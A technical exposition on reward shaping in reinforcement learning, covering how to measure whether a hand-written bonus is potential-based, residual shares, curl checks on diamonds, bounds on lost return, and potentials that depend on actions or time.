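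One test of the method used six films from a Netflix dataset. The films' average ratings had drifted over 74 months, so the test compared two films only through customers who had rated both in the same month. Conflict among the comparisons was measured by a "cyclicity ratio", which has the same formula as the residual share. The reported ratio was 0.30 when the comparisons recorded only which film each customer preferred, 0.77 when they averaged the differences in score, and 1.15 when they averaged the log ratios of scores. A least-squares residual share can't exceed 1 if the fit and the ratio use the same weights, so the 1.15 must come from some other calculation or an error, and the other two figures deserve some caution as well.

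To find the source of the conflict, they compared the sum around each triangle with the fitted difference between two of its films. The sum was larger in only two cases, by factors of 3.6 and 4.1, and both concerned the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*. That order did change with the method. The preference data put *October Sky* ahead, and the other two versions put *Witness* ahead. All three versions placed *The Waterboy* last. A single ratio could not have shown that one pair of films was in doubt while other parts of the ranking stayed the same.

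The second dataset, exchange rates between seven currencies, had no conflict. The logarithms of the exchange rates, which correspond to the bonus, summed to zero around every triangle, up to machine precision. A nonzero sum would let a trader make money by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars, just as it lets an agent collect a bonus by riding in circles.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, extend the method to wins and losses and estimate the uncertainty in the consistent and cyclic parts. The uncertainty estimates are useful for noisy contests, such as the animal dominance data they study, but the point estimate is enough for a bonus computed by code.

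### Potentialness of games

Game theorists use the same split to predict whether players who learn by trial and error will settle down. In a potential game, one function of all the players' choices gives the amount that any player gains by switching. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, measure how close a game comes to this. They treat each combination of choices as a point and each switch by one player as an arrow, and write the player's gain on the arrow. They then split the gains into a potential part and a cyclic part and define

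potentialness = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖cyclic part‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The absence of squares makes these values hard to compare with residual shares directly. A bonus with residual share ρ would have a potentialness of √(1 − ρ) / (√(1 − ρ) + √ρ), which is 0.63 for the two-state example.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a potentialness of 1. Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has a potentialness of 0. Battle of the Sexes scores 0.94 although it is not a potential game. Bichler and colleagues also generated a million random games of each size and ran a learning rule on samples of them. Learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 (a residual share above about 0.69) and mostly converged in games above 0.6 (a residual share below about 0.31). Larger random games had lower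 potentialness on average.

Among economic games, all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, had very low potentialness, and learning did not converge. Learning did converge in first-price and second-price auctions, which had much higher potentialness. But when Bichler and colleagues mixed the two parts of each game in different proportions, the level of potentialness at which learning began to converge differed from game to game, so their results do not give a reward designer a cut-off to use. They also concern whether several learners reach an equilibrium, whereas the designer wants to know whether one agent's optimal policy has changed.

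### Finding the conflicting transitions

Sorting the transitions by the size of their residuals is the obvious first step, and it is often enough. In the two-state example, however, least squares made the residuals almost equal in size, so sorting them does not reveal that the designer put the bonus on a single transition.

Diamonds are more informative. A diamond consists of two two-step paths with the same start and the same end, for example from s through x to t and from s through y to t. Under a potential-based bonus, both paths have the discounted total γ²Φ(t) − Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues define the curl of a bonus on a diamond as the difference between the two totals,

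F(s, a, x) + γF(x, b, t) − F(s, a', y) − γF(y, b', t).

Computing it requires no fit and no weights. The two-state example has four diamonds whose sides pass through different states:

| Start and end | Side 1 | Side 2 | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | A→B→A: 1 | A→A→A: 0 | 1 |
| B to B | B→A→B: 0.9 | B→B→B: 0 | 0.9 |
| A to B | A→B→B: 1 | A→A→B: 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B to A | B→A→A: 0 | B→B→A: 0 | 0 |

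The two largest curls both come from comparing a round trip with waiting, so the table shows which behaviour the bonus wrongly encourages. In a larger task, one can compute the totals of all two-step paths between each pair of start and end states and keep only the largest and the smallest, instead of listing every diamond.

A nonzero curl proves that the bonus is not potential-based. Zero curl on every diamond implies that the bonus is potential-based if the transition graph is diamond-complete, γ is below 1, and the bonuses are bounded. Jenner and colleagues call a transition graph diamond-complete if any two transitions out of the same state can continue to a common next state.

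To see why, suppose two endless runs start from the same state. Their first steps form two sides of a diamond, and the condition supplies the other two. These new arrows form further diamonds with the next steps of the runs, and repeating this fills a grid between them. The first n steps of either run lead, after n more steps through the grid, to the same far corner. One of these routes can be turned into the other by switching sides of one diamond at a time, and no switch changes the discounted total. The totals of the two runs can therefore differ only in the discounted bonus after step n, which goes to zero as n grows. All runs from a state thus have the same total, and the potential is minus that total.

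The condition fails in the earlier example, where the agent moves from the start state S to X or Y and stays there forever. The two branches never meet, so no diamond has two different sides and every curl is zero. Yet a bonus of 1 for arriving in X is not potential-based. The curls don't show this, but the regression does because it uses the self-loops at X and Y.

Small curls can also be misleading. Put ten states in a ring, let the agent step either way, and give +1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step. At γ = 0.99, stepping clockwise and back earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and stepping anticlockwise and back earns −0.01. These two paths form a diamond with a curl of only 0.02, and every other diamond with different sides has a curl of the same size. But an agent that circles clockwise forever earns a discounted return of 100, and one that circles anticlockwise earns −100.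 With equal weights, the residual share is 1, because the bonuses on the steps out of each state cancel, as do those on the steps into it. Without discounting, the curls would be zero, and the bonus would be a global cycle of the kind that Jiang and colleagues describe, which no local check can find.

### Constant bonuses and state-only bonuses

In a task that never ends, a potential function can exactly fit a constant bonus c on every step, such as a time penalty of −1. Setting Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state gives γΦ − Φ = c. The residual share is then 0, which is correct because every policy receives the same total bonus.

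In a task that ends, the answer depends on the terminal state. Suppose the agent can go from S straight to the terminal state T or take a detour through M, each step earns a bonus of 1, and γ = 0.9. If the regression is free to choose Φ(T), it sets all three potentials to −10 and reports a share of 0. With Φ(T) fixed at zero, the best potentials are about −1.32 at S and −0.71 at M:

| Transition | Bonus | Fitted part | Residual |
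|---|---|---|---|
| S→T | 1 | 1.320 | −0.320 |
| S→M | 1 | 0.680 | 0.320 |
| M→T | 1 | 0.712 | 0.288 |

The squared residuals sum to 0.288 and the squared bonuses to 3, so the residual share is about 0.096. The share should be nonzero because the detour earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in bonuses and the direct route earns 1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same requirement of a zero terminal potential by a different argument, based on the link between shaping and an agent's initial action values.

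Diamonds can also detect this conflict, although the two routes differ in length. Jenner and colleagues treat a terminal state as one where the agent waits forever. If waiting there earns no bonus, the direct route becomes S→T→T, and the curl between it and the detour has magnitude 0.9. The self-loop also enforces the condition on the potential, because a zero bonus for waiting requires (γ − 1)Φ(T) = 0.

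A bonus g(s) that depends only on the current state, such as a reward for each step spent in a marked area, can rarely be derived from a potential over states. The potential would have to satisfy γΦ(s') = g(s) + Φ(s) for every successor s' of s. The right-hand side does not depend on s', so all successors of s must have the same potential. If the agent can wait in s, then s is one of its own successors, and every neighbour the agent can step to must have the same potential as s. In a connected grid world with a waiting action, all potentials are therefore equal and g must be constant.

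One exception is a bonus that depends only on the stage, when every run passes through the same numbered stages without waiting or going back. This bonus fits exactly because all successors of a state lie in the next stage and can share a potential.

In the two-state task, a bonus of 1 for each step that begins in B and 0 for each step that begins in A has a share of 0.22 at γ = 0.9. Subtracting 0.5 from every bonus leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged but raises the share to 0.45, because the constant part had made the first share misleadingly low.

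### A jump at γ = 1

Constants also explain why the residual share jumps at γ = 1 in the original two-state example, where only the move from A to B earns a bonus. The share is 0.251 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.25 as γ rises towards 1, but it is 0.5 at γ = 1.

When γ = 1, the fitted part is zero on the self-loops for any potentials, so only the difference d = Φ(B) − Φ(A) matters. The fitted part is d for moving to B, where the bonus is 1, and −d for moving back, where the bonus is 0. The best fit is d = 0.5, which gives a residual of 0.5 on each move and a share of 0.5.

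When γ is slightly below 1, the regression can also use a constant potential. Each unit of the constant changes the fitted bonuses very little, but the constant can be as large as needed. To contribute 0.25 to every fitted bonus, it must be −0.25/(1 − γ), which is −25 at γ = 0.99 and −250 at γ = 0.999. Subtracting 0.25 from each of the bonuses 1, 0, 0 and 0 lowers their sum of squares by 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, exactly the size of the jump. At γ = 1, a constant potential contributes nothing, however large it is. Jenner and colleagues mention this fact as the reason the fitted potential is not unique without discounting.

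A designer who trains with γ = 0.99 therefore can't approximate γ as 1 in the regression, and undiscounted ranking software gives the wrong share for a discounted task. The jump does not occur if the transitions connect every state to a terminal state whose potential is fixed at zero. A constant then can't be added to all the potentials, and the share changes smoothly up to γ = 1.

### Squared, absolute and maximum error

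Least squares is one of several ways to measure the distance from a bonus to the nearest potential-based one. For the two-state example at γ = 0.9, three common measures give these results:

| Error measure | Value for the bonus itself | Smallest value any potential can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.251 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Largest absolute value | 1 | 0.263 |

A potential explains three quarters of the bonus when the fit is measured by squared error, but none of it when measured by absolute error, because spreading a residual of 1 over several transitions does not reduce the sum of the absolute residuals. Both measures are zero for exactly the same bonuses, so the choice between them matters only when the fit is imperfect.

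Minimising the absolute or the maximum error requires a linear program. The maximum is the measure to check for rare faults. One residual of 1 among ten thousand transitions with bonuses of about 1 adds only 0.0001 to the squared share, but an agent may learn to repeat that transition at every opportunity. Regret bounds, which limit how much worse the agent's policy can be under the base reward, also start from the largest residual. In research on games, Bichler and colleagues used squared error and noted that an earlier measure by Candogan and colleagues used the maximum.

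### The effect of weights

The share depends as well on how often each transition appears in the log, if counts serve as weights. In the two-state example, give the two moves a weight of 1 and vary the weight of the two waiting steps:

| Weight of each waiting step | Residual share at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.60 |

The bonus is the same in every row, but it looks almost potential-based in the log of an agent that rarely waits, because two potentials are enough to fit the two moves. When the agent mostly waits, most of the bonus appears to be in conflict.

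No choice of weights is neutral, so Jenner and colleagues include the weights in their definitions. In a continuous state space, even "equal" weights depend on the units and coordinates used for the state, so measuring speed on a logarithmic scale, for example, would change the result. Counts from an early policy may also be a poor guide to the transitions the trained agent will use. If the share changes a lot between equal weighting and weighting by counts, the residuals on rare transitions are worth examining.

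Weights also affect the fitted potential and can even reverse the order of two states. In an undiscounted example from Xing, item A beats B by 1, A beats C by 1 and B beats C by 5. With equal weights, the least-squares scores are about 2.67 for A, 3.33 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B above A even though A won their direct comparison. The residual share is 0.31. If the comparison of A with B has more than twice the weight of each of the others, the fit ranks A first.

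## What the residual says about the optimal policy

The residual share depends on the weights, the discount factor and any harmless terms in the bonus, so there is no fixed value at which the optimal policy changes. Summing the residuals along the agent's runs, with the same discounting as the return, does show whether it changes.

### The exact effect on a comparison of policies

Write the bonus as its fitted part plus the residual r:

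F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + r(s, a, s').

Along any run from s₀, the fitted parts telescope to −Φ(s₀), so the total bonus is the total residual minus Φ(s₀). Jenner and colleagues compare this telescoping to the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Let G(π; X) be the expected return of policy π from s₀ when the reward is X. For two policies π and π', the terms −Φ(s₀) cancel, which leaves

G(π; R + F) − G(π'; R + F) = G(π; R) − G(π'; R) + [G(π; r) − G(π'; r)].

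The bonus changes the comparison of two policies by exactly the difference in their discounted residual returns. This holds for every bounded Φ that is zero at terminal states, even if it fits poorly. With Φ = 0, the residual is the bonus itself. A better fit doesn't change the difference in residual returns, but it makes the individual residuals smaller, which helps limit how large that difference can be.

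### A bonus that changes the best policy

The two-state example has had no base reward so far. Suppose the task pays 0.3 for each step of staying in B, with γ = 0.9 as before and a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B. An agent that starts in A has three simple options:

| Behaviour from A | Base return | Total bonus | Total residual | Base return plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay | 2.7 | 1 | −1.76 | 3.7 |
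| Move back and forth | 0 | 5.26 | 2.50 | 5.26 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −2.76 | 0 |

The designer added the bonus to encourage the agent to go to B. Without the bonus, the agent should go to B and stay there. With it, moving back and forth forever is better, and the agent never collects any base reward. This is also true from B, where staying is worth 3 and moving back and forth is worth 4.74.

In every row, the total bonus exceeds the total residual by 2.76, which is −Φ(A). The residual returns of the first two policies differ by 4.26, which is more than the 2.7 lead that going to B and staying had.

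Reducing the bonus for the move from 1 to 0.6 would have left the best policy unchanged, because going to B and staying would earn 3.3 and moving back and forth would earn 3.16. The best policy changes once the bonus exceeds about 0.63. The residual share is 0.25 in all these cases because it does not depend on the size of the bonus. A designer therefore has to compare the residuals with the base reward, in the same units, to predict a change of policy.

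### A limit on the loss

The exact comparison requires the residual returns of particular policies, which a designer rarely knows before training. The largest residual gives a cruder guarantee that covers all policies.

Let δ be the size of the largest residual on any possible transition. Let π* be optimal for the base reward and let π̂ be optimal with the bonus. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* under R + F, the identity gives

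G(π*; R) − G(π̂; R) ≤ G(π̂; r) − G(π*; r).

The left-hand side is the base return that the agent loses because of the bonus. Each residual return on the right has absolute value at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). If training only finds a policy within ε of the best return under R + F, the loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) + ε.

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses the same step to extend policies computed for a finite set of rewards to all nearby rewards. If a reward changes by at most η, every policy's discounted value changes by at most Hη, where H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ). *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves a finer inequality for any two rewards, with a separate limit for each state and action. The inequality multiplies the difference between the rewards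 by the difference in how often the two optimal policies visit each state and action, so residuals on transitions that neither policy uses do not contribute to the loss.

In the two-state example the largest residual is 0.276, so the limit on the loss is 2 × 0.276/0.1, or about 5.5. The actual loss from A is 2.7. Fitting the potential to minimise the largest residual lowers δ to 0.263 and the limit to 5.26, and no potential can lower it further. With some base rewards, the loss comes close to this limit. If the task gives a reward of 0.52 for each step of staying in A and nothing in B, staying in A is worth 5.2. With the bonus, moving back and forth is worth 5.26, so the agent prefers it and loses the entire 5.2.

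The factor 2/(1 − γ) grows from 20 at γ = 0.9 to 200 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 at γ = 0.99, a designer needs every residual below 0.0005.

### Why a small average error guarantees nothing

The two-state example shows that the root mean square of the residuals, which least squares keeps small, cannot replace δ in the bound on the loss. If the log contains one wait in each state for every hundred moves in each direction, and the counts are used as weights, the residual share is 0.005 and the root mean square residual is about 0.05. Using 0.05 for δ would limit the loss to 1, but the agent still loses 2.7 because the bonus has not changed.

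The residuals on the two moves are almost zero in this fit, but those on the rare waiting steps are −0.52 in A and −0.47 in B. The policy the designer wants waits in B at every step after the first.

An average error can limit the loss if the log resembles the behaviour of the policies in question. Let e be the root mean square residual. Suppose that, at every time step, both π* and π̂ use each transition with at most K times its frequency in the log. The mean squared residual that either policy meets at any step is then at most Ke², so the expected size of the residual is at most √K·e, and the loss is at most

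2√K·e/(1 − γ).

Waiting in B makes up about 0.5 per cent of the log, and the desired policy always waits there from the second step onwards, so K is about 200. The limit on the loss is then 14, which is correct but of little use.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem with the same constant K. Their distance between rewards, EPIC, removes potential-based terms from both rewards and then measures how closely the remainders correlate over a chosen distribution of transitions. An agent trained on one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times this distance when judged by the other reward R, where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of R. They note that finding the smallest K requires both optimal policies, which are often impractical to compute. They recommend a distribution that covers all plausible transitions. In a finite task, a uniform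 distribution over all combinations of state, action and next state always works, with K at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

### The same guarantee in games

Game theory has a close counterpart to the limit on the loss. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) study games that are close to potential games. They call a combination of choices an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own choice. If the payoffs in two games never differ by more than ε₀, every ε₁-equilibrium of one game is a (2ε₀ + ε₁)-equilibrium of the other. As with rewards, the factor of 2 arises because the gain from switching is the difference between two payoffs, and each can be off by ε₀. There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ) because each player chooses only once.

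Weighted least squares gives the potential game nearest to the original game. If the two games are a distance α apart, any ε₁-equilibrium of the potential game is a (2α/√h + ε₁)-equilibrium of the original, where h is the smallest number of strategies that any player has.

Squared error gives a guarantee here because α comes from a sum over all combinations of choices, not an average over a sample. Each squared difference in payoffs has a weight of at least h in that sum, so no difference can exceed α/√h. The same reasoning applies to rewards if every possible transition has a weight of at least 1. No residual can then exceed the square root of the sum of squares, which is 0.50 for the two-state example with equal weights. This limits the loss to 10, nearly twice the limit from the largest residual, and the limit tends to become looser as the number of transitions grows. Candogan and colleagues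 also expect tighter guarantees from a fit that minimises the largest error.

### One-time milestone bonuses

Designers often give a one-time bonus when the agent reaches a milestone, such as picking up a key. The bonus depends on whether the agent already has the key, so the state has to include a flag that records this.

Suppose the bonus is 1, γ = 0.99 and the task never ends. Suppose also that Φ is 0 in every state before the agent has the key and 1/γ in every state after. When the agent picks up the key, the potential gives γ × (1/γ) − 0 = 1, exactly the bonus. On each later step it gives 1 − 1/γ, or about −0.0101, while the hand-written bonus is 0, so the residual is about 0.0101.

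This looks like an excellent fit. In a log with a hundred later steps for every key, the residual share under equal weights is about 0.01, and the least-squares potential can only lower it. But the later residuals, discounted back to the step on which the agent picks up the key, add up to

0.0101 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 1.

Together, the residuals are worth as much as the whole bonus. A true potential-based bonus would give the agent 1 for the key and then take it back in small amounts, whereas the hand-written bonus lets the agent keep it. An agent would fetch a useless key if doing so reduced its base return by less than 1. The problem does show up in the largest residual, since 2 × 0.0101/0.01 gives a limit of about 2 on the lost return.

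In an episodic task, a potential Φ that is −1 before the agent has the key and 0 afterwards fits the bonus better. It reproduces the bonus for the key and the zeros on all later steps, including the last. Each step without the key has a residual of −0.01, and ending the episode without it has a residual of −1. The milestone bonus therefore acts like a small penalty for delay and a large penalty for never getting the key.

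If the key opens the only door to the goal, every successful policy must fetch it, but the penalty for delay can still change the route. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. One route reaches the key after 10 steps and the goal after 60, and another reaches the key after 30 steps and the goal after 50. The second has the higher base return, 0.605 compared with 0.547. A bonus of 1 for the key adds 0.165 more to the first route's return than to the second's, which is enough to make the agent take the longer route to the goal. A bonus of 0.2 adds only 0.033 more, so the second route remains better.

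Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about milestones in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study of rewards written by language models. They write that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which runs the agent prefers. Their main tests used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with γ = 0.99. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

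One generated reward for this task gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of runs. Another gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps holding the key can collect a discounted total of up to 1 from the last term, five times the reward for picking it up. In a short training run with this reward, the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time.

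Over three revisions, the language model was given the results of short training runs. It removed the bonus for holding the key, kept the milestone bonuses and added a penalty for going 60 steps without movement. An agent trained on the final version succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Across ten repetitions of the procedure, success averaged 97.6 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent without any bonus. Wang and colleagues did not require the rewards to be potential-based and did not claim policy invariance. A bonus can evidently leave a residual and still help an agent do the original task.

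### Residuals that do no harm

The penalty for lack of movement is often safe, even though there may be no potential that reproduces it. An optimal policy that never stands still for 60 steps never incurs the penalty, so its return stays the same. The penalty doesn't raise any other policy's return, so this policy remains optimal however large the penalty is.

The two-state task allows a direct comparison of harmful and harmless bonuses. The base reward is again 0.3 for each step of staying in B, and all four transitions have equal weight:

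| Bonus | Residual share | Best behaviour from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for moving from A to B | 0.25 | Move back and forth |
| 0.6 for moving from A to B | 0.25 | Go to B and stay |
| −5 for moving from B to A | 0.25 | Go to B and stay |
| 0.3 for staying in B | 0.75 | Go to B and stay |

The bonus with the highest share doubles the base reward R. Any bonus of the form cR with c above −1 multiplies the base reward by the positive number 1 + c, so it preserves the ranking of all policies. A potential can fit such a bonus only if one can fit R. Gleave and colleagues allow for this in their definition of equivalent rewards, which combines positive scaling with potential-based terms. A designer can do the same by adding a column to the design matrix that contains each transition's base reward. The regression then estimates c along with the potentials. If the fit is exact and c is above −1, the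 bonus does not change the optimal policy.

A residual can also be harmless because it averages to zero over the possible next states. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor drifts left or right with equal probability, and the bonus is 1 for a drift to the left and −1 for a drift to the right. The average bonus is zero whatever policy the robot follows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls this kind of change S'-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average for any state and action. The paper proves that two rewards give the same optimal action values in a given environment if and only if they differ in this way. This guarantee may fail if the transition probabilities change. If the real floor slopes and the robot drifts left 60 per cent of the time, each such step gives an average bonus of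 0.2, and the robot has a reason to seek out slippery patches.

The same paper describes every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies in a given environment. The new reward R₂ must have a function Ψ over states that satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Ψ is the new optimal value function. The condition lets a designer lower the reward for suboptimal actions by any amount, as with the penalty of 5 for leaving B. To check it, however, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, and someone who already knows this has little need for a bonus.

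A residual is also harmless if it is too small to make a suboptimal action optimal. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the optimality gap of an action as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the return an agent loses by taking that action once and then acting optimally. Residuals of size at most δ change each optimal action value by at most δ/(1 − γ), apart from the shift of Φ(s) that all actions in a state share. If 2δ/(1 − γ) is smaller than the smallest nonzero gap across all states, no suboptimal action can become optimal, though the residuals may break ties between optimal ones.

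In the two-state task, waiting in A for one step before going to B reduces the return from 2.7 to 2.43, a gap of 0.27. Leaving B has a larger gap of 0.57. The condition therefore requires δ to be below 0.0135, which allows a bonus of about 0.05 for moving from A to B. The optimal policy actually changes only when the bonus exceeds 0.63, so the guarantee is very conservative.

These examples explain why a large residual cannot prove that a bonus does harm in a particular task. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. In their example, the next state is random and unaffected by the action, so if rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same and a wrong reward causes no loss. For fixed transition probabilities, however, *STARC* (2023) defines a family of reward distances that bound the worst-case loss from above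 and below, and that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same. Such a distance between R and R + F is unaffected by any part of the bonus that is harmless because it only rescales the base reward.

### Replacing the bonus with its fitted part

A designer who finds a troubling residual can remove it by giving the agent only the fitted part of the bonus. This preserves the optimal policies even if the fit is poor, provided the potential is bounded and zero at terminal states. In the two-state task, the replacement adds 2.76 to every policy's return from A. Going to B and staying then has a return of 5.46, compared with 2.76 for moving back and forth, which restores the original order. The training code should compute γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on every step, including for transitions absent from the log.

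The worse the fit, the less of the designer's advice the fitted part keeps. When the residual share is 1, as it is for the bonus for circling a ring of states clockwise, the fitted part is zero, so replacing the bonus with it is the same as deleting the bonus. Even a fitted part that keeps most of the advice may not make learning faster.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the source of the 2003 result on initial action values, shows what a potential-based bonus does during learning. It compares two agents that use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table Q(s, a) of estimated returns and adjusts an entry after each step. One agent receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in every state s. After a step from s to s', the first agent adjusts its entry in proportion to the error

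R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

The second agent's table contains Q + Φ, so its error is

R + γ maxₐ' [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so we can move it outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Given the same experience, the tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between action values in a state, so under these rules both agents also choose actions with the same probabilities.

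Replacing the bonus is therefore equivalent to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, and bad estimates can slow the agent down. Wiewiora notes that when the agent has to find a goal, initial estimates below the true values can make the time to first reach it exponential in the number of states and actions. The time is polynomial if the estimates are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

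The fitted potential in the two-state task has this problem. It corresponds to initial values of −2.76 in A and −2.24 in B, whereas the optimal values are 2.7 and 3. Suppose an agent starts with a table of zeros, receives the fitted part as its bonus and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it stays in A on its first step, it receives 0.276. The estimate for staying rises above zero while the estimate for moving remains at zero. The bonus therefore leads the agent to keep staying, and it never finds out that B is better unless it sometimes acts at random.

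*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* proposes fixing this by adding a constant to every potential. An action becomes more attractive after its first trial if its reward, including the bonus, exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial action value, and less attractive if it falls short. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every potential changes the bonus on every non-terminal step by b, so the designer can choose b so that the rewards for the right actions exceed this threshold. In the two-state task, b = −0.276 raises both potentials by 2.76, to 0 in A and 0.525 in B. Staying in A now earns nothing, and moving to B earns 0.472. The ranking of policies is unchanged, but the agent no longer gets stuck by staying in A first.

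The paper shows that even a perfect potential needs suitable initial action values. In a 25-by-25 grid world, the potential was the optimal value function. With initial action values of −1 or 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps. With initial values of 0, it learned quickly but its performance took longer to settle, and with 0.01 that delay disappeared.

Terminal states limit what an offset can do, because their potential has to stay at zero. Suppose each step has a base reward of −1, γ = 0.99 and the initial action values are zero. The paper's formula cancels the −1 with b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 100. Entering any terminal state then gives a bonus of 100, whether the agent has reached the goal or fallen off a cliff. The optimal policies do not change, but early in training the agent may learn to end episodes as soon as it can.

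The size of the potential matters for a similar reason. If the only base reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the initial values are zero, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. A potential above 1 makes the total reward for the final step into the goal negative, so that step looks like a mistake at first. A potential below 0 makes ending a run without reaching the goal look like a success. A designer can multiply a fitted potential by a constant to bring it into this range without changing the optimal policies.

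The link to initial values is exact only when both agents see the same sequence of steps, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes as unrealistically strict. The paper also cites work proving that certain shaping rewards speed up agents that learn a model of their environment. When a neural network replaces the table, a designer cannot easily set the initial values state by state, so a potential-based bonus is often the more practical way to supply the same information. Some methods are intended to keep all of the designer's advice by turning an arbitrary bonus into a potential over states and actions that changes as the agent learns.

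## Potentials that also depend on actions, time or history

So far, the regression has fitted only potentials that depend on the state. Letting Φ also depend on the action, the time step or the history of the run cannot increase the residual, because every state potential is still available. But the agent still trains on the same bonus, so a residual that shrinks for this reason is no evidence that the bonus is safe.

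### Potentials over states and actions

Designers often want to encourage an action, such as braking before a bend, and not a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) over state-action pairs. In the version that Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, build on, the bonus for a step is

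γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The bonus therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as on the transition.

A potential that depends on actions is awkward to write by hand. Harutyunyan and colleagues imagine an expert who sets Φ to 1 for the favoured action in one state and to 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, an agent that takes the favoured action receives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so the potential discourages the action the expert wanted to encourage.

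Going from a bonus to a potential is much easier. A state potential is a value function for −F, and the same idea works with actions. Pick any fixed policy μ, and let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of −F when the agent takes action a in s and follows μ afterwards. This Φ satisfies the Bellman equation

Φ(s, a) = −E[F(s, a, s')] + γE[Φ(s', a')],

and rearranging it gives

E[γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)] = E[F(s, a, s')].

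The potential reproduces the bonus on average, whatever the bonus is. If the transitions and μ are both deterministic, the fit is exact on every step where the next action comes from μ.

In the two-state task with γ = 0.9 and a base reward of 0.3 for each step of staying in B, suppose the designer mistakenly gives a bonus of 0.5 for staying in A. An agent that starts in A can now earn 5 by staying there forever, compared with 2.7 for going to B and staying, so the bonus changes the best policy. A regression on state potentials gives a residual share of 0.75. Now let μ be the policy that always stays:

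| Action | Best base return after it (Q) | Φ(s, a) | Q − Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2.43 | −5 | 7.43 |
| Move from A to B | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Stay in B | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Move from B to A | 2.43 | −4.5 | 6.93 |

If the next action is always to stay, this Φ reproduces all four bonuses exactly. Staying in A, for example, gives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. The residual is zero, but the bonus is as harmful as before.

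The last column of the table shows the drawback of including actions. The discounted bonuses from (s, a) onwards telescope to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned value would leave B and settle in A. To recover the right policy, it has to act greedily on Q + Φ, where Q now stands for the values it learned with the bonus. An agent trained in the usual way on the hand-written bonus does not make this correction.

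The exact fit also needs a log in which the agent always takes the same action in a given state. F(s, a, s') does not depend on a', so an exact fit requires Φ(s', a') to be equal for all next actions that occur in s'. If the log contains every next action, Φ then depends only on the state, except in a start state that the agent never re-enters, where Φ(s, a) can still fit any bonus for the first action. Letting Φ depend on actions can still improve an imperfect fit. For the original bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, with all eight combinations of transition and next action weighted equally, the share falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

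### A potential that changes over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential change while the agent learns. The bonus is

γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s'. The potential that the agent receives on entering a state is the same number that it gives up on leaving, so the sum still telescopes, to −Φ(s₀, t₀). This total does not depend on the action, and the agent can compare its learned values without a correction.

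The proof shows that an agent's policy can converge even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had assumed. Devlin and Kudenko illustrate this with random potentials that keep changing. They also show that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial action values no longer holds, because values set before training cannot reflect later changes to Φ. An agent shaped with a changing Φ may therefore explore differently from one given initial values, although a single agent still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

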